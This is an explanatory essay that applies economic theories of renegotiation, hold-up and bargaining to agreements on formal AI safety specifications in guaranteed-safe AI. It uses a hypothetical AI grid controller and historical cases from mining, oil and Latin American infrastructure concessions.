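# Renegotiation and hold-up in agreements on AI safety specifications

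## What do parties agree on when they bargain over a safety specification?

A safety specification is a formal statement of what an AI system must not bring about, often an upper bound on the probability of a harm. Writing it in mathematics lets a computer check a system against it. When the system affects several parties, they have to bargain over the specification, and the bargaining may continue after they sign. The parties go on to spend money and revise their beliefs, and one of them may gain bargaining power. Renegotiation means changing an agreed term after signing, with the consent of those whose consent the agreement requires. Hold-up means using another party's sunk investment to extract better terms from that party. Economists have studied both for decades in ordinary contracts, but whether their theory fits agreements on AI safety is still mostly an open question.

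In a hypothetical case, a developer has built an AI controller for an electricity grid. The grid operator wants it because it balances supply and demand more cheaply than the present control room, and a public authority has to license it. The three agree that the controller may run the grid only while the proved yearly probability of it causing a serious blackout stays below 1 in 10,000. Nobody has signed such an agreement, but *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding thesis of a British research programme, listed grid balancing among the likely early demonstrations.

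### What the proof covers

The word "proved" points to guaranteed-safe AI, a family of methods that *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines by three components: a safety specification, a world model and a verifier. The world model is a mathematical description of the environment, which for the grid would include demand, weather, failing lines and the people in the control room. The definition requires it to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and to err on the side of caution where it can. The verifier checks whether the system meets the specification, given the world model, and produces a quantitative guarantee, such as a proof or a bound on a probability.

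Dalrymple and colleagues want a proof because testing can find failures but can't rule out others. They give the example of ChatGPT, which OpenAI evaluated for months, but whose safeguards users got round within a day of release. A proof covers every case in the world model but nothing outside it. They calculate that if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that provably meets its specification over n steps in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

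With one step per hour and an error chance of one in a million per step, the formula gives about 0.9913 for the grid over the 8,760 hours of a year. The chance that the proof's premise fails at some point is therefore up to 0.87 per cent, which is 87 times the agreed 1 in 10,000. A failed premise need not cause a blackout, but the proof offers no protection when its premise fails. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that the model should include its own uncertainty, so that the verifier counts it, and that every approach to safety rests on assumptions, which are at least made explicit in a world model. Both replies seem right, and they mean that the parties are bargaining over the assumptions as much as over the number.

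In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's second thesis, of May 2026, Ammann doubts that it will be tractable to prove in closed form that a neural network keeps a power grid stable, and puts more hope in neural certificates. These are compact mathematical objects that an AI system finds by training and that a small trusted program can check far more easily than anyone can find them. The easy check is useful for the bargain because the authority can run it itself instead of trusting the developer's word. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this with nuclear treaties, several of which became possible to ratify largely because each state could verify what the others were doing. The check mostly settles disputes over whether the controller complies with the specification, but the parties can still disagree about what the specification should require.

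### Which terms are open

The parties need to define the harm. "Serious" needs a threshold for how many households lose power and for how many hours, and "caused by it" needs a baseline. Dalrymple's sample specification bounds the probability that an AI controller injures someone who would have been unharmed had the AI done nothing. On a power grid, "nothing" is ambiguous. If it means that nobody balances supply and demand, blackouts would happen anyway, so the controller causes almost none by definition. If it means that the old control room keeps running the grid, the controller causes every blackout the old staff would have avoided. The developer and the authority could sign the same sentence with different baselines in mind.

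The bound can also be more complex than a single number. Safety engineers in nuclear power and aviation often use a societal risk curve, which plots how often accidents happen against how many people they kill. A figure of 1 in 10,000 is one point on such a curve. ARIA asked for ways to draw these curves for AI in *Safeguarded AI* (2024), a call for research proposals. A curve gives the parties something to trade, since an authority might accept a looser figure for brief local outages in return for a stricter one for a national blackout.

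The parties also have to agree on what counts as proof. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 (no quantitative guarantee) to 10 (a sound bound with a proof short enough for humans to read), and hold that strong guarantees need level 8 or above. Dalrymple's thesis for the programme also accepts level 7, where an estimate is certain to be right only in the limit of infinite computation. Since the proposal's advocates have set different thresholds, a developer and a regulator can be expected to do so too.

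The choice of world model probably matters most. Suppose that nearly all the blackout risk comes from severe storms, and that the verifier returns a risk of 1 in 12,000 on a model with one such storm every ten years. If a new climate study then puts the figure at one every five years, the proved risk doubles to 1 in 6,000, and a controller that used to pass now fails, though its code is unchanged. Human behaviour raises a similar problem. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest giving the model a set of possible behaviours for each person and having the verifier check them all. A wider set is safer but harder to satisfy, so its width is a bargaining term even though it looks like a modelling detail.

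The parties also need to agree on what happens when verification fails. Nobody can simply switch off a grid controller, so the system needs a backup. Dalrymple's thesis describes a backup policy that performs less well but meets the specification in a wider range of situations. Dalrymple and colleagues add the option of a fixed term, after which operations stop or move to a safe mode unless the controller passes verification again. The parties would have to decide how long the term is and who bears the extra cost while the backup runs. These technical clauses also determine the conditions each party faces during any later talks.

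The least developed of these terms is who may amend the agreement. Dalrymple and colleagues write that collective deliberation should ideally determine the risk criteria, but their definition contains no rule for changing them. The programme's engineers clearly expect changes. In the programme's thesis, Dalrymple asks for version control of models and specifications, and for an interface to develop "new safety specifications in light of shortfalls". Such software makes amendments easy to draft and check, but does not settle who must approve them. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, discuss how much weight each group of stakeholders should have at each stage of building an AI system. They want this decided democratically, so that nobody can override collective input with a technical argument. A revised storm model is a technical argument,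 and it can undo a bargain even if the agreed number stays the same. Somebody must also have the right to decide cases that the specification does not mention.

### Surplus, fallbacks and the Nash solution

Bargaining theory describes this with a few concepts, which are easiest to see in money. Suppose the controller is worth 100 units a year to the developer and the operator together, and they divide this sum through a licence fee. While talks are stalled, the developer earns 10 from other work and the operator earns 30 with its old control room, and these amounts are their disagreement payoffs. The surplus is what they gain together by agreeing, here 100 − 10 − 30 = 60.

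The Nash bargaining solution, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950, selects the outcome that maximises the product of the parties' gains over their disagreement payoffs:

(developer's payoff − 10) × (operator's payoff − 30)

Suppose the parties have 100 to divide, and without an agreement the developer would get 10 and the operator 30. The product of their gains over these disagreement payoffs is largest when the developer gets 40 and the operator 60, since 30 × 30 = 900, while an even split gives only 40 × 20 = 800. Each side receives its disagreement payoff plus half the surplus, so a party gets more if it would do better without an agreement.

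An outside option, by contrast, is what a party receives if it leaves the talks for good. If a foreign grid offers the developer 25, the offer does not change the outcome in the standard theory, because the developer already expects 40 and its threat to leave would not be credible. If the offer were 50, the operator would have to match it.

The parties can use the same method to choose the bound itself. The figures below, also invented, show each party's gain over its disagreement payoff under three possible bounds.

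| Yearly blackout bound | Developer | Operator | Authority | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 40 | 35 | −5 | ruled out |
| 1 in 10,000 | 25 | 25 | 15 | 9,375 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 8 | 12 | 30 | 2,880 |

The loosest bound fails the authority's participation constraint, which requires that a party expect at least as much from staying as from leaving. Here a party's outside option is assumed to equal its disagreement payoff. Of the other two bounds, the Nash solution is 1 in 10,000. The gains in the first row add up to 70, more than in any other row. Two companies in that position would agree on a side payment, but a licensing body cannot normally sell its consent, so the parties may have to forgo some of the joint gain.

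All these numbers can change over time. Economists call the situation before an uncertainty is resolved or an investment is made *ex ante*, and the situation afterwards *ex post*. Ex ante, the grid parties do not know how stormy the next decade will be, and the operator still has its old control room. Ex post, they have seen several winters, and the operator may have closed the control room and dismissed its staff. If so, its disagreement payoff has fallen, and the developer would get more if the parties divided the 100 units again, which makes hold-up possible.

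Whether the parties divide it again depends on commitment, the ability to make one's own later change of mind ineffective. A machine-checked specification does not supply commitment by itself, because a verifier checks whatever specification and world model its users load into it. Suppose that in the third year the verifier returns 1 in 6,000 and rejects the controller under the agreed bound. If the backup takes over, as the agreement provides, the parties are carrying out their bargain. If all three instead sign a new bound of 1 in 5,000, they have renegotiated it, and the verifier will certify the controller against the new bound.

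### How bargaining entered the research

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds research in the United Kingdom, put £59 million behind Dalrymple's programme. The aim was a "gatekeeper", an AI-based safeguard that lets another AI system act only within agreed and verified limits. Dalrymple saw early on that proofs of compliance with arbitrary specifications carry a risk of their own, because the specifications may not reflect everyone they affect. One strand of the programme, called sociotechnical integration, was therefore to develop ways for groups to deliberate over acceptable risk, and to suggest "quantitative bargaining solutions". (Dalrymple separately modelled when rival powers would cooperate on such a pathway at all.)

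In October 2024 ARIA offered £3.4 million for this strand, to be split among two to six teams for up to 18 months. It asked which social choice mechanisms or bargaining solutions could best deal with "irreconcilable differences in stakeholders' goals, risk tolerances, and preferences". Social choice theory is the study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. One approach ARIA gave as an example was to search the efficient policies for one that implements the bargaining solution in a reasonable number of steps. That approach treats the bargain as something to compute from a given set of preferences.

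ARIA funded the project "Aggregating Safety Preferences for AI Systems" (ASPAI), under Markus Brill of the University of Warwick. The grant supported *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026), a social choice study of collective consent. Paul Goldberg, a member of the team, also co-wrote the work closest to the grid negotiation, *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (Choo, Goldberg and Teh, 2026). That paper considers deployments that go ahead only if every stakeholder accepts them. Each stakeholder has a private minimum bar, which the paper likens to a participation constraint, and answers only yes or no to a proposal. Choo, Goldberg and Teh look for an option, or a random mixture of options, that clears all the bars.

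A mixture of options can satisfy every party even when no single option does. In one example from Choo and colleagues, three stakeholders have thresholds of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.3, and each of the three available options fails to meet at least one of them. A mixture with weights of 25, 60 and 15 per cent gives the stakeholders 0.64, 0.725 and 0.32, so all three accept. The same approach could work for the grid. Suppose the controller's proved risk is 1 in 9,500 a year, which is just too high. If the controller runs for nine hours in ten, a backup with negligible risk covers the other hour, and the danger is spread evenly over the year, the total risk falls to about 1 in 10,600. When no mixture works, Choo and colleagues' procedure establishes that too, and they advise redesigning the options instead of searching further.

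This account of the grid agreement leaves out two things. The procedure returns some acceptable mixture but doesn't specify how the parties should share the surplus, whereas a rule like Nash's does. It also keeps the bars for acceptance fixed. Choo and colleagues note that stakeholders commonly judge a proposal against a reference point such as the system now in production. That system is the old control room before signing and the AI controller a few years later, so there is no reason to expect the bars to stay where they were. This last step is an inference from their model, which has no second round.

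In the ARIA interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (28 November 2025), Dalrymple explained that the programme around this work had changed because frontier models had improved faster than expected. A specialised team to train AI systems for the gatekeeper no longer seemed worth funding, since frontier models would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA stopped selecting that team and widened the mathematical toolkit instead. Ammann, who had taken over as programme director by May 2026, reports that £18 million once meant for machine learning has moved to the toolkit, and that "timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely". The programme now focuses more on making society resilient, and its first field of application is cybersecurity.

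Ammann's thesis still includes a call for quantitative bargaining solutions, and adds the case in which information about people's preferences and attitudes to risk is incomplete. Grid balancing remains on the list of possible uses. If anything, the fading of an international consensus makes small agreements like the one between the developer, the operator and the authority more relevant, because without a common standard, parties will have to settle specifications case by case and can reopen them the same way.

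Little published work applies renegotiation theory to formal safety specifications. Researchers on AI specifications have mostly studied how to reach an agreement, while the economists who studied what happens to agreements afterwards focused on supply contracts, loans and employment. Applying their theorems to the grid controller is therefore an inference, and each theorem must be checked for assumptions that a machine-checked term might violate.

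## Why can a party be held up after it has invested?

The standard explanation of hold-up dates from the 1970s. *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) gives its best-known illustration, in which an owner installs a printing press for one newspaper publisher at an agreed $5,500 a day. That price just covers the daily costs of $4,000 for the machine and $1,500 for running it. The next-best customer would pay $3,500. Once the press is installed, the publisher can cut its offer to a little over $3,500, and the owner will still accept because no other customer would pay more. The owner stands to lose almost $2,000 a day.

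The publisher can be held up too. A newspaper can't print Tuesday's edition on Thursday, so the press owner might report unusually high maintenance costs and ask for more than $5,500. Klein and colleagues point out that book publishers face less of this risk because they plan further ahead and can use a press anywhere in the country.

The press is a specific investment because it is worth much more inside the relationship than outside it. Competition before signing gives little protection, even if twenty press owners bid for the job, because once the machine is installed, the publisher and the winner have only each other to deal with. Williamson (1985) called this change the fundamental transformation in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*. In his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics* (2009), he added that some investments become specific only during the contract, as people learn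 to work with a particular partner.

Even a careful contract may not prevent this, because parties often cannot specify every relevant contingency. Hart and Moore (1988), in *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation*, asked how far a built-in procedure for revising the price could fill these gaps. They found severe limits, because the parties can always rescind the contract and negotiate a new one. Often the parties cannot contract on the investment either. A court can count the sensors a grid operator has bought, but it can hardly judge how carefully the engineers fitted them to the controller.

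A party can still be held up under a clear and enforceable contract. The press owner's threat to remove the machine is illegal, but Klein and colleagues consider it credible because the publisher would lose money from the first day and a court would take much longer to act.

### Why the operator may never invest

The same steps apply to the grid controller, with new and simpler figures. The operator has to spend 40 units adapting its grid, and the controller then brings in 100 for the operator and the developer to divide. Both companies have a disagreement payoff of zero, and the authority has already approved the bound. Before the operator spends anything, the surplus is 60, and the Nash bargaining solution gives each company 30. They can sign a contract under which the operator pays the developer 30 of the 100 and keeps 70, which covers its 40 and leaves it 30.

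After the operator has adapted the grid, the developer asks to reopen the price. The operator can't recover the 40 it spent whether or not they agree, so that amount no longer affects what either side gains from agreeing. The surplus is now 100, and an equal split gives each company 50. After subtracting the 40, the operator nets 10 instead of 30.

The operator would still invest for a net gain of 10. But suppose deployment also raises the developer's disagreement payoff to 40. Having a controller running on a real grid brings the developer's engineers short jobs elsewhere, which they can do only while talks are stalled. Agreement now adds only 60 to what the two parties would have without it. The developer gets 40 plus half of 60, which is 70, and the operator gets 30. After its outlay of 40, the operator has a net loss of 10.

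An operator that foresees this never invests, so the project never produces its 60 units, and the developer gets nothing instead of the 30 in the original contract. The developer would willingly promise in advance not to renegotiate the price, but once the operator has spent the money, the developer does better by breaking that promise. Paying part of the 40 in advance may not help either. If no court can verify the investment, the operator could take the payment and adapt the grid badly or not at all.

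Let *V* be the value to be divided, *d* the developer's disagreement payoff, *o* the operator's, and *I* the operator's outlay. The operator receives (*V* − *d* + *o*)/2 and invests only if this exceeds *I*. With *V* at 100, *I* at 40 and *o* at zero, the operator stops investing once *d* reaches 20. It also stops if *d* is zero and *o* falls to −20, so the operator has as much reason to watch its own disagreement payoff as the developer's.

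Hold-up can also reduce an investment without preventing it. Suppose another 10 units of engineering would raise the controller's value by 16. The two companies together would gain 6, but the operator would pay the whole 10 and receive half of the 16, so it would lose 2 and choose not to do the work. Pei and Vairo (2023), in *Reputational Bargaining and Inefficient Technology Adoption*, trace the general result to Grossman and Hart, who showed in 1986 that a party invests inefficiently unless it has all the bargaining power. Grossman and Hart assumed that bargaining is efficient and that everyone can observe the investment, so the loss occurs before the talks begin, and making the talks smoother does not recover it.

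### Two sources of leverage

The developer's 40 came from jobs that its engineers could do during the talks. If the 40 instead came from a permanent contract with a foreign grid, which the developer could take only by leaving the talks for good, it would be an outside option. In the standard model, the split would then stay at 50 to 50. Modellers have often confused the two cases because they look so similar.

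In the model, the parties take turns. One proposes a split, and the other accepts it or refuses and makes a counter-offer one round later, with no limit on the number of rounds. Each party values a payoff less the later it arrives, so it multiplies next round's payoff by a discount factor between 0 and 1 to get its value today. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) sets out the solution, in which the proposer offers the other party exactly what refusing would be worth to it. Suppose the parties are splitting 100 and both have a discount factor of 0.99. A party that refuses becomes the proposer next round, so refusing is worth 0.99 times the proposer's share. If that share is x, then x + 0.99x = 100, so x is about 50.25. As the rounds get shorter, the split approaches 50 to 50.

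A foreign contract worth 40 doesn't change the split, because the developer gets almost 50 by staying. If the contract is worth 60, the operator matches it but has no reason to offer more, so it keeps 40.

A disagreement payoff of 40 works differently because it reduces the developer's loss from waiting. Suppose the parties would split the value evenly and each round of delay destroys 1 per cent of it. The operator then loses 0.5 per round. The developer also loses 0.5 but earns 0.4 while it waits, so its net loss is only 0.1. It can hold out for a larger share until both sides lose the same amount by waiting. This happens when the developer gets 70 and the operator gets 30, where each loses 0.3 per round.

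| Developer's position | Developer receives | Operator receives | Operator's net after spending 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alternative | 50 | 50 | 10 |
| Disagreement payoff of 40 | 70 | 30 | −10 |
| Outside option of 40 | 50 | 50 | 10 |
| Outside option of 60 | 60 | 40 | 0 |

Which model fits depends on why the parties want to settle. In *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986) compared impatience with the fear that talks will break down. They found that both lead to the Nash solution when the pressure to settle is very small, but only "with the proper disagreement point chosen". For parties who are merely impatient, that point is what they receive while they wait. For parties who fear that talks may collapse by accident, it is what they would receive after the collapse. Suppose a new government might cancel the grid project at any moment,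 leaving the developer with a foreign contract worth 40 and the operator with nothing. The foreign contract then counts as the developer's disagreement payoff, and the split moves to 70 to 30 even though the developer would never choose to leave.

The result for outside options also depends on the order of moves. It holds when a party can leave only after refusing an offer, so that the other side always has a last chance to improve its terms. If the developer can instead leave as soon as the operator rejects the developer's proposal, it can threaten to leave unless the operator accepts. Binmore and colleagues report that the operator believes this threat in some equilibria but not in others.

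Abreu and Manea, in *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, study a seller that can trade with one of two buyers. If the developer's controller is worth 100 to the home operator and 40 to the foreign grid, the outside option principle predicts a price of 50. They find that very patient parties could settle on any price from 50 to 100, possibly after costly delay, and that the principle needs further assumptions to hold. A weak rival bidder may therefore help the developer. *An Outside Option Experiment* (1989) describes a laboratory test in which the principle predicted agreements fairly well, and better than treating every outside option as a disagreement payoff.

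In the grid case, an advantage affects a party's disagreement payoff if the party can use it and still return to the negotiations, and it is an outside option if using it ends them. An old control room that the operator keeps staffed raises its disagreement payoff, because the staff can run the grid during a dispute. A rival supplier that would need a five-year exclusive contract is an outside option for the operator. A foreign company's offer to buy the developer outright and close the grid business is also an outside option. The public authority can suspend the licence during a dispute, which changes what the companies earn while they wait, or revoke it, which ends the talks. Revocation is a credible threat only if the public would be better off without the controller than on the terms offered.

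Some advantages give a party no leverage in this model. Suppose the developer sells copies of its software abroad for 40, and the sales continue whether or not it agrees with the home operator. The developer's disagreement payoff is 40, but the total to be divided rises to 140, so the developer ends up with 90 and the operator still gets 50. A developer can therefore grow much richer without being able to demand more from its existing partners. It gains leverage from income that an agreement would end, or from an alternative good enough that it would leave its partner to take it.

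### The investments in guaranteed-safe AI

Williamson's lecture lists several kinds of specific asset, including physical equipment, human skills, assets tied to a site, capacity dedicated to one customer, brand names, and assets whose value depends on timing. Edlin and Reichelstein (1996) mention a classic site-specific case, a power station built next to a coal mine. Extending the list to guaranteed-safe AI is an inference.

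The world model's methods for simulating weather or demand can serve many grids, but its model of this network's lines, protective relays and staff is worth little to anyone else. If the developer pays for that specific part, the operator can offer a lower price once it exists. If the operator pays and the model works only with the developer's software, the developer can hold up the operator instead. Ownership of the files therefore matters a good deal, as much for control as for cost.

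Certificates are specific to the terms of the agreement as well as to the parties. If the parties loosen the bound, the old certificate remains valid, because a risk proved to be below 1 in 10,000 is also below 1 in 5,000. If the authority tightens the bound or adopts a new storm model, the developer may have to train and check another certificate at its own expense. The authority could therefore ask for unrelated concessions in return for keeping the current storm model, although it might equally be revising the model for good reasons.

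The need to retrain staff mostly exposes the operator to hold-up. Its staff learn the alarms, usual behavior and failure modes of one controller, and much of that knowledge is useless with a competitor's product. The operator's dependence grows as its staff gain experience, so after three years it may find changing supplier much harder than it expected when it signed. The developer has a similar but smaller problem with engineers who have spent those years working on one customer's grid.

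Dismantling the old control room is the most dangerous step for the operator because it removes the operator's fallback. Suppose that without the room, each stalled negotiation leaves the operator with a payoff of minus 20 because it has to buy emergency help. By the formula above, its share falls from 50 to 40. If the operator can restore its disagreement payoff to zero by spending 5 to keep the room ready, its share rises by 10, even if nobody ever uses the room. Klein and colleagues count such standby facilities as waste caused by the fear of hold-up. On a grid they are not pure waste, because guaranteed-safe AI needs a backup anyway. The authority is also exposed, though it has spent nothing. Once the old room is gone, suspending the licence could cause a blackout, which makes the authority's threats less credible.

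Parties can also protect themselves by making their investments less specific. Klein and colleagues expect this, and Williamson notes that a product redesigned this way may perform worse. A developer worried about hold-up might build a generic world model that fits any grid. Such a model leaves out much of what engineers know about this network, so it has to allow for more possibilities. The verifier may then be unable to prove that the risk is below 1 in 10,000, so the threat of hold-up can weaken the guarantee even if no one breaks a contract.

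### When the benefit falls on others

Safety work has a further handicap, which depends on who benefits from it. Pei and Vairo distinguish selfish investments, which improve the investor's own position, from cooperative ones, which help the other side. A developer makes a selfish investment when it makes its software cheaper to run. If others can't see the saving, they can't immediately demand a lower price in response. Pei and Vairo cite a 2001 result by Gul that hidden selfish investments are approximately efficient even when the investor makes no offers, provided the other side can revise its offers frequently.

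Secrecy discourages cooperative investment. The investor gains only if the other side pays more for the improvement, and it won't pay more for something it can't see. Pei and Vairo note that a seller has some incentive to invest if the buyer can observe the work, and none otherwise.

Much safety work resembles this cooperative case. Suppose the developer can spend 10 on checking the storm model against historical weather records, and that this would reduce the expected damage from blackouts by 30. If the operator bears the damage and can see the improvement, the value to be divided rises by 30, and the developer's half leaves it 5 ahead. If the operator can't see the improvement, the developer loses 10. The developer also loses 10 if households bear the damage, because neither company then gains from the work, even when both can see it.

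The authority represents the households, but it normally can't pay a company for extra safety. It can only grant or refuse a licence, so the developer gains from bringing the proved risk below 1 in 10,000 but gains nothing from reducing it further. Paying directly for cautious work or making companies liable for blackouts would change these incentives, but would either use public money or make the project less attractive.

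Verification solves part of the problem by making work on the proof visible to the operator and the authority, so the developer can expect some return on it. It does not make work on the world model's accuracy visible. A developer acting on these incentives would therefore spend its money on the controller and the certificate, and too little on checking the assumptions behind them. If the developer paid 10 for better storm data, the data might even double the proved risk and show that its own product fails.

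### Does reputation remove the problem?

Companies may rarely hold each other up, because they want to do business again. Klein and colleagues cite Stewart Macaulay's 1963 finding that firms mostly rely on informal understandings and very seldom on legal sanctions. Williamson also accepts that most people do what they say most of the time, but sees the danger of hold-up in unusual disturbances when the stakes are high.

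Klein and colleagues state that reputation works only if the future business a party would lose by cheating is worth more today than the gain from cheating. In the first version of the grid example, the developer gained 20 by reopening the price, which raised its payment from 30 to 50. Suppose a good reputation brings it 4 a year in extra profit indefinitely, starting next year, and its yearly discount factor is 0.9. The reputation is then worth 4 × 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 36 today, which is more than 20, so the developer keeps its word. When its disagreement payoff rises to 40, however, reopening the price brings it 70 instead of 30. That gain of 40 exceeds 36, so the same reputation no longer restrains it.

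The operator could offer a larger premium from the start, but it would have to foresee how far the developer's position will improve. Klein and colleagues show that a party cheats when it expects to gain more from cheating than the other party had allowed for. This seems quite likely with AI, since developers know more than their customers about what their next systems will be able to do. Safeguards based on reputation also become more expensive as the sums at stake grow, and replacing a national control room involves very large sums.

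The length of the relationship also matters. With only three more years of extra profit ahead, the developer's reputation is worth about 10, less than the 20 it could gain even in the milder case. If everyone knows which year is the last, neither side can trust the other in that year. The year before then becomes the last one in which trust could matter, and the same reasoning applies to it, so the whole arrangement can fail. Klein and colleagues suggest two remedies. An outside enforcer can hold money that a cheat would forfeit, or a firm can own a brand name that it could sell, so that it suffers a loss whenever it cheats. The brand name could restrain a developer that supplies many grids, because operators in other countries will hear how it treated the first one. It does less to restrain a public authority whose leadership changes after an election.

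For reputation to deter hold-up, outsiders must also be able to recognise misconduct. In the printing example, the publisher might claim that its newspaper is losing money, and the press owner might blame repairs. The parties to a safety specification have a more plausible excuse. If the developer says the storm model is too pessimistic and asks for a looser bound, it may be right, or it may be exploiting the operator's dependence. Other customers would need to understand the model to tell the difference. If they can't, they may punish honest requests or overlook opportunistic ones.

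A party can also build a reputation for stubbornness instead of fairness. Pei and Vairo model a buyer and a seller who may each gain by appearing unwilling to change an offer. Before the talks, the seller privately decides whether to adopt a technology that lowers its production costs. If the possible saving is large, the buyer is tempted to offer a low price that only a seller with the new technology could accept. This takes away part of the seller's gain from adoption, so the seller sometimes keeps the old technology, and the talks sometimes drag on. In their model, serious under-adoption occurs only when the technology's social benefit is large enough, which is also when under-adoption does the most harm.

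They suggest that this may help explain why some farmers were slow to adopt Bt cotton, which needs less insecticide. In Pakistan's Punjab, only 62 per cent of the large landholding households in one sample grew it, though they say poor access to credit could also be a cause. Applying the model to the grid is again an inference, but it implies that a developer might not use a much cheaper method of verification if it expects a stubborn operator to claim most of the saving.

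## What happened to bargains in older industries once the investment was sunk?

Mining and oil companies have long experience of hold-up by governments. A government that wants a copper mine first offers a foreign company good terms, because the company could invest in another country and the government can't run a mine alone. The company can't move the mine once it is built, so the government then raises taxes or adds conditions, and in extreme cases takes over the mine. Raymond Vernon of Harvard University called this pattern the obsolescing bargain in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971).

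Sunk cost is only part of the explanation. Eden, Lenway and Schuler (2004) point out in *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* that the country also needs the company less over time, because local firms learn the technology and may eventually replace it. The original terms can also start to look like a poor deal if the mine earns far more than anyone expected and the company sends the profits abroad.

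*Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation* (Thomas and Worrall, 1990) cites a count of at least 1,535 firms in 76 developing countries that had to give up ownership between 1960 and 1976 through expropriation, forced sale or similar pressure. Those firms held 4.4 per cent of the foreign-owned assets in those countries. Rich countries also revised their terms, though more gently. Britain changed its basic tax on North Sea oil several times, and the rate went from 45 per cent in 1978 to 75 per cent in 1982.

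Some companies defended themselves well. When Chile nationalised its copper industry in 1971, the American company Kennecott obtained nearly full compensation, with help from allies it had cultivated in Chile and abroad. Anaconda, which had no allies in Chile, received nothing. Foreign oil companies in Canada could not move their wells, but they defeated a national energy programme by enlisting the American government, moving their rigs out of the country and cancelling new investments.

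### Where the pattern failed

Kobrin (1987), in *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries*, examined 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 developing countries. Relative bargaining power explained the terms they obtained, but it did not shift steadily towards the host country as it had in mining and oil. Such a shift could happen where the technology was mature and the factory had few links to a global network. Where technology kept changing and production was spread across countries, power shifted to the host country very slowly, and the company's power could even grow.

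A government that seizes such a factory gets the building but loses the next product and perhaps the export market. The country's own businesses may also come to depend on the company. Eden and colleagues write that the Mexican government was strongest when foreign car makers first wanted to enter its market, and that the companies gained power once local suppliers and dealers relied on them. Vernon himself had allowed for such reversals. When oil production moved into deep water and became technically harder, the oil companies regained some of their power.

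Kobrin measured bargaining success by the parent company's share of the subsidiary. This measure is imperfect because some companies want a local partner anyway, and it is a poor guide to taxes. In a 1995 study, Vachani tracked foreign companies in India from 1973 to 1985 and separated the result of a single negotiation from the trend over several. Companies with advanced technology and large investments kept their terms better in the long run. The finding on size fits poorly with the simplest version of the theory, in which a larger sunk investment only gives the host government more leverage.

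### When the company reopens the contract

In a concession, a government gives a private company the right to run a public service for a fixed period and collect the revenue. *Granting and Renegotiating Infrastructure Concessions* (Guasch, 2004) covers more than 1,000 concessions granted in Latin America and the Caribbean between 1985 and 2000. It counts a contract change as a renegotiation only if the change was significant and the contract had not provided for it, which excludes scheduled price reviews.

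The parties renegotiated 30 per cent of the contracts, or 41.5 per cent excluding telecommunications. The share was 74.4 per cent in water and sanitation and 54.7 per cent in transport, but only 9.7 per cent in electricity. On average the renegotiation came 2.2 years after the award, although the contracts were meant to run for 15 to 30 years.

Operating companies requested 61 per cent of the renegotiations, governments 26 per cent, and both together the rest, although Vernon's theory suggests that governments would make most of the requests. The companies also gained more often. Of the renegotiated contracts, 62 per cent ended with higher prices for users and 19 per cent with lower ones, and in 69 per cent the company won a delay in its investment targets. A water company can't move its pipes, but it still has leverage because the city needs water while it looks for another operator. Guasch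 attributes the low renegotiation rates in electricity and telecommunications partly to competition, because governments could usually turn to another supplier in those sectors if a company threatened to leave.

Leverage does not explain every request. A company may have asked for new terms because the government had refused an agreed price rise, or because a currency crisis had made its foreign debts more expensive. Others probably bid too low on purpose. Outside telecommunications, the parties reopened 46 per cent of the contracts awarded by competitive bidding, but only 8 per cent of those negotiated directly with one company. Guasch attributes the difference to the generous terms that companies obtained in direct talks, which gave them less reason to ask again.

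In his data, the parties reopened 70 per cent of the contracts that specified how much the company had to invest, but 18 per cent of those that set targets for results. They also reopened 61 per cent of contracts where no regulatory agency existed and 17 per cent where one did. A bound on the probability of a blackout is a target for results, so a specification might be fairly stable under an established regulator. This inference rests on raw shares, and the contracts may have differed in other ways. If the Latin American pattern holds, the parties would first reopen the developer's duty to spend money on keeping the storm model up to date.

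*The Obsolescing Bargain Redux*, a study from Stanford University's Program on Energy and Sustainable Development, covers private power plants that sell to a public grid, often under a long contract with a state utility. Investors built such plants in more than fifty emerging countries, with very uneven results. Investment soared in the 1990s and collapsed after the Asian financial crisis. Eden (2000), in *The realist adjusts the sails*, writes that Vernon feared a repeat of the obsolescing bargain in Asian utilities because political risk insurance was encouraging companies to invest too fast. The collapse alone does not prove him right, since a financial crisis would have stopped new projects anyway.

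### Why investment starts small

If governments can seize what companies build, why does anyone invest? Thomas and Worrall's answer, in a model they published in final form in 1994, is that a government that seizes one investment loses all the later ones. Each year the company invests, output appears, and the government either keeps its agreed payment or takes everything. No court can stop it, but after a seizure the company never invests again. The government therefore honours the contract only if

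payment now + δ × (value next year of all later payments) ≥ this year's whole output

where δ is the discount factor.

In one of their examples, output rises with the square root of investment. Scaled to convenient numbers, an investment of 100 yields 200, and no other amount gives a larger surplus. If the discount factor is 0.9 and the company has all the bargaining power, their conditions imply this plan:

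| Year | Company invests | Output | Government receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | 128 | 0 |
| 2 | 51 | 142 | 0 |
| 3 | 63 | 158 | 0 |
| 4 | 77 | 176 | 0 |
| 5 | 95 | 195 | 0 |
| 6 onwards | 100 | 200 | 22 |

In the first year the government could seize 128. The payments of about 22 a year that begin in year six are also worth 128 to it in the first year, so it has just enough reason to wait. A year later those payments are closer and worth more, so the company can safely put more at risk.

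The company could invest 100 from the first year if it paid the government 20 a year from the start. Its profits would then be worth 800 today, against about 847 under the gradual plan. The government would receive 200 instead of 128, so the gradual plan leaves the two together about 25 worse off. The company starts small with a patient government because that lets it pay the government less. If the government is less patient, full investment may never be possible.

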